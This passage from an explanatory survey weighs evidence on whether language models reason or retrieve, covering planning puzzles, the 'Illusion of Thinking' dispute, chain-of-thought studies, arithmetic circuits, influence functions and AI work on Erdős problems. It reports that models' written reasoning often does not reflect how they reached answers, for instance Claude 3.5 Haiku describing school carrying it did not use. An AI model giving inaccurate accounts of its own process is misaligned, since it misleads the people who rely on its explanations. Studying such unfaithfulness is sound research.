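In a last experiment, the researchers listed the legal moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved any of the puzzles, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. But the prompt gave the model only the current board, the legal moves and its previous move, so it couldn't carry a plan from one call to the next or see which older positions to avoid. A person with no memory of the game might go in circles too. The 30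 and 68 per cent are better evidence of what GPT-5 could do, and they show a real weakness. That weakness matters less in practice because, as the researchers note, models can often solve such puzzles by writing a short search program.

Bohnet and colleagues found a similar limit inside Blocks World when they looked at the length of plans. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, all at Google DeepMind, tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro on problems whose shortest solution they could calculate. In most of these problems no tower held more than one of the blocks needed for the goal. If d is the number of blocks on top of a needed block, then clearing it takes 2d moves. Stacking g needed blocks takes another 2(g − 1), so the shortest plan has

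2 × (sum of all the d's) + 2(g − 1)

moves. In one of their examples, one needed block lies under seven others and the second lies under three. The shortest plan therefore has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 moves.

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with over a hundred needed blocks, while both conventional planners failed at around 25. But the detailed results are weaker than the abstract's claim that the models follow the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". In tests that increased the number of needed blocks, about 58 per cent of Gemini's plans were valid and only 21 per cent were as short as possible. When each tower contained two needed blocks, it still solved about 58 per cent of the problems, but only 10 per cent optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent too long.

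The likely explanation is that Gemini had a good routine for clearing towers one by one, which gives a shortest plan when the towers don't affect each other and a wasteful one when they do. The conventional planners had no such routine and had to search an enormous number of combinations, so beating them on these problems doesn't mean Gemini plans better in general. Bohnet and colleagues also described the blocks as an abstract graph, without mentioning towers or tables. Gemini still solved many problems, but in the test that increased the number of needed blocks, it started to fail sooner. The researchers take this as evidence of real reasoning about structure, though they admit in a footnote that they can't rule out repeated use of a pattern.

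For someone relying on such plans, the irregular pattern of failures may matter more than the average score. Gemini's successes and failures were mixed together over a wide range of problem sizes, and it sometimes solved the graph version of a problem after failing the Blocks World version. GPT-5's results on the 8-puzzle did not fall steadily with difficulty either. This supports the second step of the critics' argument, that users can't tell in advance where errors will occur. That is a minor problem in these domains, because a program can check a plan in moments.

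### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025 a group at Apple, including several of the researchers behind the kiwi problem, published the best-known attack on reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper used four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. One was Blocks World. Another was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the checkers puzzle, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap places. In the river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

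The group compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, with ordinary models, which don't. One such pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking turned on. The group took 25 samples at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, which varied between puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero.

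Two further results made the paper famous. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm for the solution didn't help. The second result seems especially damaging, because a model that has been given the method only has to carry it out.

*The Illusion of Thinking* soon drew a reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply argues that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out long answers. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the Apple group asked models to list every move. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and thirteen need 8,191. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the thirteen-disk answer alone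 exceeds the limit of 64,000 tokens, even if the model has a correct method for solving the puzzle.

The objection is sound for the largest towers, but the Apple group reports that the models started to shorten their reasoning well below the length limit. The checkers puzzle also needs far fewer moves, a minimum of 120 with ten pieces of each colour, so a lack of space is a poor explanation for failures there.

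A small error rate could explain more. If a model writes each move correctly with probability 99.9 per cent, independently, it completes the ten-disk tower about 36 per cent of the time and the twelve-disk tower less than 2 per cent of the time. Its scores would seem to collapse even though it knew the method and rarely made a mistake. This would also explain why models failed when given the algorithm, since knowing the method doesn't prevent copying errors. A clerk writing out four thousand moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, but an ordinary program wouldn't, and people who give a computer a long procedure expect that reliability. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

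The *Comment* also objects that some of the puzzles had no solution. The Apple group used a three-person boat for all the larger river crossings, and under these rules such a boat can't get six or more pairs across, so a score of zero on those puzzles is the fault of the test. The *Comment* adds that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, because the Tower of Hanoi has a long solution but a simple rule gives every move, whereas a river crossing can be short and still require trying several possibilities. The Apple results therefore show that the reasoning models of early 2025 became unreliable on long tasks, but are much weaker evidence that the models couldn't reason.

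Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributed the Apple results, among others, to a quirk of obsolete models. He told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that models from GPT-5.5 onwards did not have the problem. The magazine reports no test of this claim, and Bubeck suggested that someone should revisit the results. The planning studies support part of his claim. GPT-5, which predates the models he meant, produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved Blocks World problems far larger than those in the older tests, but it too began to fail at large sizes. Newer models can evidently solve much larger problems, but none of these results shows that the limit is gone.

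### Right answers and unreliable explanations

A correct answer to a puzzle doesn't show how a model found it. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied this using visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer an abstract rule from examples. Reasoning models scored very well, but Quanta Magazine reports that they did so partly through "surface-level 'shortcuts'". For instance, a model might find a rule about the numbers that encode the colours when the designer intended a rule about shapes. Both rules can fit the examples and give the same answer, so the difference matters only in new cases where their answers differ. High scores on such puzzles are therefore weaker evidence of general reasoning than they appear, although finding any rule that fits a new puzzle takes more than recalling an answer.

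Kambhampati's group argues against looking for a model's method in its chain of thought. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their case against calling this text reasoning, gives more detail of the experiments in which small networks learned as well from unrelated working as from correct working. The networks had to find paths through mazes, and the unrelated working came from a different maze. The working had a strict format, so a program could check every step a trained network wrote. Correct paths often came after invalid working, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

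Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped working. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that the network benefits from a consistent pattern in the data, whether or not the pattern makes sense. They also tested a network trained on complicated mazes on trivial ones with no walls between start and finish. It often produced extremely long working and failed, so the length of the working did not indicate how hard the problem was.

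Other groups have corrupted or removed the reasoning text that language models write. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that rows of dots could replace a readable chain of thought on some tasks. In 2025 a team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested reasoning models with published weights on maths questions and found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps had hardly any effect on the answer. Deleting half of them barely lowered the scores.

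Kambhampati explains all this by treating the chain of thought as an addition to the prompt. Some extra text makes a correct answer more likely, and training teaches the model to write such text for itself. On this account, which fits his comparison with muttering, the model still produces its answer by approximate retrieval.

The experiments show that the text need not describe the process that produces the answer, but they don't show that this process is recall. Every extra token, even a dot, gives a network more computation before it answers, which it could use for a calculation that never appears in the text. Even if half the steps are unnecessary, the other half may still be needed. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens of intermediate text for each step of the shortest plan, over a wide range of problem sizes. They would expect this if the model used the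 text to keep track of the blocks. But this is only a correlation, and the maze experiments show that such a correlation can break down on unfamiliar problems.

The small-model results apply only partly to frontier models. They mean that a plausible chain of thought does not prove that a model has reasoned. One cause may also apply to larger models, since DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for correct final answers. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this kind of training encourages faithful explanations.

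But a network trained only on mazes has never seen words used for anything else. A frontier model has learned from a vast amount of text in which each step follows from the last, and it may use the meaning of those steps. The researchers who spoke to the magazine agreed that negative findings, especially on small models, may not carry over to the latest products. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on those products, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the raw text. It is therefore unknown how much of a frontier model's performance depends on meaningful steps.

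Whatever the answer to that question, reading a model's working is a poor substitute for checking its result. Kambhampati's group showed people a model's answers, which they couldn't verify themselves, with or without the intermediate text. The text made people more willing to accept the answers, including the wrong ones.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much of reasoning models' success comes from reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already produce occasionally. The second possibility fits the retrieval view, since the abilities would then come from the original training text.

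The usual way to test this is to give a model many tries at the same problem and count it as solved if any try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try will usually fail on a single attempt. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per try to 60 per cent, the single-try score improves thirtyfold, but the score over 100 tries only rises from about 87 per cent to almost 100.

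In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models with and without reinforcement learning. As Shojaee and colleagues summarise the result, both reached the same score when given enough tries, which suggests that the training had mostly brought out abilities the models already had. Kambhampati's group offers a reason to expect this. They argue that DeepSeek's method is close to training a model on its own successful attempts, and a model can't learn from a success it never has.

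However, guessing may explain part of the convergence. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 250 random guesses have about a 22 per cent chance of including the right one. A model doesn't guess at random, so its odds are probably better. Nobody finds a long sequence of legal puzzle moves by luck, which makes puzzles a fairer test. The Apple group gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and confirmed that the ordinary models caught up on an older set of maths problems. But the reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 examination, further ahead on the 2025 one, and clearly ahead on medium-sized puzzles. Neither kind solved any of the largest puzzles. Researchers at Nvidia replied to Yue and colleagues in 2025, reporting that longer training on more varied problems let a small model solve tasks that its original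 version failed at even with many tries.

The two sides are partly arguing about a definition. A model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 tries, so in a test with 100 tries it will almost certainly fail every time. If training improves each step to 99 per cent, the model succeeds more than a third of the time. One researcher could say that the training added the ability to do the task, and another that the model could already do every step and only became more reliable. Training in rounds makes these descriptions even harder to separate, because a success that was very rare in the first round may be common enough to learn from in the fifth.

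In practical work, whether training taught a model anything new matters less than how often its first answer is right. A user with a program that can recognise a correct answer can let the model try a hundred times and keep one that passes, so a 2 per cent success rate may be good enough. Otherwise, the user has to search by hand through a hundred answers, about 98 of them wrong, and a higher first-try success rate would save a great deal of checking.

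## How models do arithmetic, and which training documents they draw on

There are a million pairs of whole numbers below 1,000. A network with eight billion weights has room to store the sum of every pair, so correct answers to these sums can't show whether the network calculated or remembered them. For ten-digit numbers there are about 10²⁰ pairs, roughly ten million times the number of tokens in a ten-trillion-token training text. A model that can reliably add any two ten-digit numbers must therefore do something other than recall whole sums.

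A model may still recall parts of its answers. The school method of addition needs only 200 stored facts (the sum of each pair of digits, with and without a carried 1) and a routine for applying them column by column. A pupil who uses it is both remembering and calculating. The case for the retrieval view depends on how large the remembered pieces are, and whether the model's way of combining them works for all numbers or only for some.

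Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models got more sums right when the numbers were common in the training text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) note that studies critical of models' reasoning commonly find that it depends on how often similar problems appear in training. A calculator adds rare numbers as accurately as common ones, so this dependence suggests that the models of the time relied on remembered text.

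Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023 that accuracy on multiplication fell as the numbers grew longer. This is weaker evidence, because multiplying longer numbers takes more steps. Two three-digit numbers require nine single-digit products, and two ten-digit numbers require a hundred. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a small error rate at each step would lower accuracy on longer problems even if the model used a correct method.

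Irregular errors are harder to explain this way. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on sums with numbers up to 100, which they had to answer without writing out any steps. Meta's Llama-3-8B got 99.4 per cent of sums of the form A + B + C right, but only 29.6 per cent of those of the form A − B + C. A person who can work out A − B + C can also work out A − B, but its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 97.7 per cent on the first form and 51.8 per cent on the second. Part of that gap may be due to spacing, which differed between the prompts with two numbers and those with three.

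Researchers need a model's weights to see what happens inside it, and the makers of the leading commercial models don't publish theirs. Most of the studies below therefore use fairly small open models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, many of them from 2024 or earlier. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, and most of the problems used numbers below 1,000, a range in which a model could store a table of answers.

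### How one network works out 226 − 68

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give the most detailed account of how models do arithmetic. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has a single token for every number up to 1,000. The prompt "226 − 68 =" is therefore four tokens, and the model must produce "158" as the fifth.

The network processes these tokens in 32 layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward part, which uses thousands of neurons to transform the information at a single position. A neuron becomes active when its input matches a pattern it learned in training, and then adds a fixed contribution to a running total. At the end, the network converts this total into a score for every possible next token. Tokens with higher scores are more probable.

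To find the parts that matter, the researchers used a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the activity of every part. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activity of one part with the recording. If that part plays no role in the sum, the answer stays the same. If it does, 158 becomes less likely or 38, the answer to the other sum, becomes more likely. They measured the effect as

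½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is a token's probability before the replacement and P\* is its probability afterwards. They averaged this over many prompts for each part of the network.

Only a few attention heads had much effect, and each copied one number or the operation sign to the equals sign's position. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network did most of the remaining computation. A simple classifier could read the answer from the network's activity at the equals sign from layer 16 onwards, but not before.

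The researchers then checked whether the parts they had found were sufficient. They replaced the activity of everything else with its average over all arithmetic prompts and measured the network's score for the correct answer relative to its highest score for any token. On a scale where the whole network is 1 and a network with every part averaged out is 0, the selected parts reached 0.96. This figure is not the share of sums they got right, and the test included only sums that the full model had answered correctly.

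About 200 neurons in each feed-forward layer, roughly 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough for arithmetic. Each of the four operations had a different set of important neurons, and about 45 per cent of those important for one operation were important for no other.

Many of these neurons respond to recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is most active when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even or in a certain range, when the result leaves a particular remainder on division, or when the two numbers are the same. A neuron that responds to the result usually raises the scores of the matching answers directly. A neuron that responds to one of the two numbers, for example because 226 is even, tends to pass that information on to later layers.

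No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one group of neurons raises the score of every answer from 150 to 180. A second raises even answers, a third raises answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a fourth raises those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. All four groups raise the score of 158, while 168 and 188 are each raised by only three. The network adds up these increases, so 158 scores highest. This combination is invented, but Nikankin and colleagues argue that the real neurons work this way, and they call the result a "bag of heuristics".

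Two further experiments support them. A matching program could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other sums. This partial drop is what one would expect if several rules contribute to each answer.

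The method also explains some mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right. But those neurons' combined effect in favor of the correct answer was slightly weaker, for example because a neuron for even numbers failed to respond to one particular even number, a gap that a proper subtraction algorithm would not have.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic by combining many small rules learned in training, choosing the combination to fit each problem, rather than by using a robust algorithm or a memorized list of sums. They also followed the open model Pythia-6.9B through its training and found that most of the rules developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

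This result supports half of the critics' description. The network has no procedure that guarantees a correct answer, but it can produce "226 − 68 = 158" without having seen it before. The researchers caution that they chose the types of rule themselves, so they may have found the patterns that people find natural. They also caution that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently, since the methods people use depend on separating the digits.

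### Dials, rough sizes and separate digits

Other groups have studied the same kind of sum and described a more orderly method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. The position along the helix represents the number's size, and the angle around it represents the number's place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit.

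Adding angles can give the last digit of a sum. On a dial with ten marks, each step is 36 degrees, so a last digit of 6 sits at 216 degrees and a 9 at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the mark for 5. The last digit of 36 + 59 is therefore 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm. In the network they describe, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine the helices representing the two numbers into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn this into an answer. At some layers, a helix described by nine numbers fitted the network's activity better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. They conclude that all three models they studied use this method.

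In 2025 Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. As *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, one pathway in the network estimates the size of the result and another works out the last digit. The estimate can be quite inaccurate, because if the answer ends in 5, any estimate between 90 and 100 is enough to pick out 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is another case of a model's explanation not matching what it did.

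Baeumel and colleagues found evidence that models work out each digit separately. They looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then replaced those neurons' activity in one sum with their activity from another. The model normally gives 578 for 347 + 231 and 773 for 261 + 512. When they replaced the activity of the units neurons in the first sum with that from the second, the model gave 573, so only the last digit changed.

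In Llama 3 8B, the swap produced exactly the intended change in 51 per cent of additions for the units digit, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. The circuit for a digit included, on average, about 60 per cent of the feed-forward neurons in each layer of the 8B model, far more than the 200 per layer that Nikankin's group needed.

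The main experiments avoided sums that require carrying, such as 36 + 59. Carrying makes it harder to handle the columns separately, because the tens digit of the answer depends on the units. Baeumel and colleagues report from extra tests that the smaller Llama model uses the same mechanisms for sums with carrying. If so, the network does something like school addition, but works on all the columns at once instead of from right to left.

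These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be reading the angle on a dial, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be part of a pathway for rough size. Nikankin and colleagues consider repeating patterns only part of the mechanism. The accounts still differ on how systematic the whole mechanism is. The helix account describes one method that should work for every number in range, whereas a bag of rules can have gaps. The errors that Nikankin's group traced to weak rules suggest that real networks fall short of the ideal method, whichever description is better.

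Language models also differ from people in how they add three numbers. A person would add the first two and then the third. Mamidanna and colleagues altered Llama-3-8B so that no token could receive information about the other numbers in roughly the first half of the layers. They then let information flow to the last token for only two layers before blocking it again. The altered network still solved 99.5 per cent of the A + B + C sums that the full network could solve, so it did not need to work out A + B at an earlier position and store it there. It did all the work specific to the sum in the remaining layers, at the last token. Longer calculations may not fit there, in which case the model has to write out the steps.

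Findings from one model may not carry over to another. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts both text and images, on sums with results below 100. They found 22 directions in the network's activity that controlled its answer. The directions most closely related to repeating dials accounted for 23 per cent of this control, compared with 84 per cent in Llama3.1-8B, so the dial account is far from complete for Gemma.

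The same study found that Gemma, which writes numbers one digit at a time, represents the whole answer before it starts to write. When two answers shared a first digit, as 52 and 57 do, the researchers swapped the hidden part of the representation without changing the first digit. The second digit then switched to the other number's in 77.6 per cent of cases.

The representation was also similar across very different prompts. The model can reach 52 from 17 + 35 or 91 − 39, given as text or as a picture. When the researchers applied directions learned from text to pictures, or the reverse, they recovered an average of 53 per cent of the effect for the same operation. After rotation and rescaling, recovery rose to 91 per cent. The network therefore represents the relations between numbers in much the same way in both formats. A model that matched each prompt to similar passages in its training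 text would not need this shared representation, though its existence doesn't show that the calculation behind it is exact.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model may solve a sum in one form and fail on it in another. Scores on reworded school problems had already shown this, but not whether the model uses a different mechanism for each form or gives the same mechanism poor inputs. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested which explanation holds in three Llama models. It presented each sum in symbols, as a short word problem and as Python code. The code was never run, so the model had to predict the number that came next.

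Accuracy in multiplication depended heavily on the form of the problem. Llama-3-8B got 75.4 per cent of products right in symbols, 96.9 per cent in code and 65.3 per cent in words. The smallest model, with one billion weights, got 21.0, 73.3 and 48.2 per cent.

The researchers used methods close to those of Nikankin's group to rank the neurons that mattered for each form and look for overlap. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer. Switching off the shared neurons badly weakened the correct answer, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

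They then took arithmetic problems that the model solved in code or words but got wrong in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same mechanism for all three forms and that failures come from the state of that mechanism. The overlap and the switching-off experiment support the first conclusion well. The corrected errors are weaker evidence for the second, because the copied neurons lie in the later layers, where the network has already begun to form its answer. The procedure may have copied the answer without repairing the calculation. The shared neurons also varied in what they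 did across the three forms. On average, only 30.6 per cent fell into exactly the same types of rule in all three, although the types mostly overlapped.

Still, the result weakens one version of the retrieval view, in which a model answers word problems from remembered word problems and equations from remembered equations. It also suggests that a model may fail on some reworded questions because it misreads the numbers or the operation in the sentence, even though it could do the arithmetic.

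### Removing the weights behind memorized text

If memorized text and general skills depend on different weights, removing the weights used for memorized text should leave the skills intact. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public.

The method relies on how sensitive the model's prediction error, known as the loss, is to changes in its weights. A small change in one direction may raise the loss steeply, while an equally small change in another direction barely affects it. The curvature of the loss measures this difference. For a single memorized passage, some directions are very steep, because a slight change stops the model from reproducing the exact wording. But each passage has its own steep directions, so these look almost flat when averaged over a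 great deal of text, while the directions that many kinds of text share stay steep.

The team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, therefore ranked the directions by average curvature and deleted the flattest ones from three of the network's later layers. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9 per cent to 3.4 per cent. The researchers then compared the model's scores on a range of other tests before and after the edit.

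| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall and barely affected logic. On one exam, the mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while the computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

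One explanation is that the model had memorized sums the way it memorized passages. Another is that arithmetic depends on precise machinery that the model uses for little else, such as the helices, and this machinery would also look flat in the average. Merullo and colleagues say that they can't tell which is right. The edit also did some general damage, making the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment does show that arithmetic and logic depend on partly different weights in this model, with arithmetic closer to recall. Critics often cite poor arithmetic as evidence that language models can't reason, but a weakness at sums may reveal little about how the same model handles an argument.

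The edit also affected some facts more than others. The model kept most of its knowledge of common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its score for naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. The model seems to handle facts that appear in many contexts through shared mechanisms, and to store rare ones more like memorized passages.

Memorizing an answer doesn't always replace calculating it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small four-layer network to add four-digit numbers and deliberately gave it the wrong answer for five per cent of the sums. It was trained on 40,000 of the 16 million possible sums and learned to answer new ones almost perfectly, judged mainly by the first digit, which it couldn't have done by recalling whole sums.

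The network also learned the wrong answers, but only later. Early in training, it correctly answered 5485 to 3012 + 2473, although its training text gave only the false answer 7143. After it had memorized the false answers, the researchers could still read the correct first digit partway through the network for about half of these sums. The last layer then replaced that digit with the memorized one. In a second task about relationships between people, disrupting the steps needed to work out the true answer also damaged the model's memory of the false one. In these small networks, at least, memorization relied on the mechanisms for calculating.

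This makes any simple test for "reasoning" or "memory" inside a network suspect. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found a single direction in a small model's activity that separated maths problems from factual questions almost perfectly, but a program that classified the questions only by which words they contained did nearly as well. The direction may therefore reflect a question's topic rather than how the model answers it.

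### Tracing an answer to training documents

A more direct test of the retrieval view is to ask which training documents made a model give a particular answer. In principle, researchers could delete a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. Doing this for even one document would cost far too much with a large model, so they estimate the result with influence functions.

The estimate has two parts. One is the small shift in the weights that would follow if training had put slightly more emphasis on the document. The other is how much such a shift would change the probability of the answer. Written out, the influence of document x is

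−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the model's error on the document fastest. H describes the curvature of the loss, as in Merullo's experiment. It is needed because the same push moves the weights further in directions where the loss curves less. The term −H⁻¹ · ∇L(x) is the resulting shift in the weights, and ∇f measures how sensitive the answer is to each weight. If f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, a positive influence means the document made the answer more likely.

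Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked five million pieces of the training text by influence for each of 80 questions per model. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The rest required simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematics questions.

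The team looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They found answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. A lack of answers in the training text doesn't fully explain these low figures. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these weren't among the most influential.

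The documents that did matter for mathematics mostly showed how to solve similar problems. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line and a textbook exercise with the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents showing how to calculate a slope were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger.

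A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern, since a page about Mount Everest doesn't help with the date a library opened. To check whether similar wording was responsible, the team repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the pattern mostly disappeared.

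Individual documents also influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones, after the team adjusted for how much information each answer contained. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply methods learned from many documents when they reason and depend more on particular documents when they recall facts.

The study's largest gap is that it covered only five million documents, a small sample of the training text, so the model might draw its mathematical answers from rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant, and partly because it would be strange to need rare documents for subtracting small numbers. They also ignored the later training on instructions and held the attention heads fixed in their calculations. They chose mathematical tasks on which the models scored at least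 80 per cent, but factual questions of which the models got half wrong. The mathematical results therefore describe easy problems that the models could already solve. Ruis and colleagues don't deny that models may recall answers to problems that appear often in training.

Within those limits, this is some of the clearest evidence against the claim that models retrieve solutions from training text. On the narrow definition of retrieval, rebuilding an answer that already exists, the models retrieved facts but not the answers to sums. On the broad definition, they retrieved a method and filled in new numbers. But a method for finding slopes works for any two points with different horizontal positions, so this kind of retrieval can work even when nobody has written down the answer.

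### Arithmetic with a calculator

These experiments all made the models do arithmetic in their weights, which people who use models for work can usually avoid. A model with a code interpreter can write a line of Python to calculate 226 − 68 and get back 158. Python adds and multiplies whole numbers of any length exactly, so it handles the 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers as accurately as the pairs below 1,000. Any gaps in the model's own arithmetic rules no longer affect the result.

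A calculator would have fixed the edited model's answer to the sheep problem, because the model had found the three numbers and only failed to add them. It doesn't help when a model copies a number wrongly, picks the wrong operation or answers without using the calculator. These errors come from reading the problem and planning the calculation, and studies of how networks add two numbers reveal little about how common they are. A company that wants a payroll total has little reason to care whether the model adds with dials or with rules, but someone may still have to check that it added the right column.

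## Research problems with no known answer

Nobody has written down the answer to an unsolved problem, so a model that solves one can't have retrieved the answer from its training text. This makes open problems a stronger test of the view that models mainly retrieve than exams or puzzles are. However, the model may have read about every method the solution needs, and some problems stay open only because nobody has tried the right known method on them. Testers also have to confirm that a problem is unsolved, which has proved difficult.

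### Solutions that already existed

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed so many problems that people lost track of which ones had solutions. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to list them on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom marked a problem "open" if he hadn't seen a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he didn't know about.

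GPT-5 had therefore done a useful web search but had not proved anything new. Other solved problems have also been mistaken for open ones. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that had settled an Erdős problem without the paper's author realising. On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). This time the model had written out a proof, but it may have reconstructed one it had read.

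By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported that Gemini, run on 700 problems marked open, had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) counted the May results more strictly. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously settled only four. Bloom adds that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

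### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem was well known. The goal is to place n dots on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Nine dots in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve.

Erdős found a better arrangement for large numbers of dots. On a grid with spacing 1, the steps (1, 8) and (4, 7) have the same length, because 1 + 64 and 16 + 49 both equal 65. With their mirror images and reversals, 16 different steps have length √65. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 turns all of them into unit distances. With the best choice of spacing, n dots give about

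n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts agreed with him.

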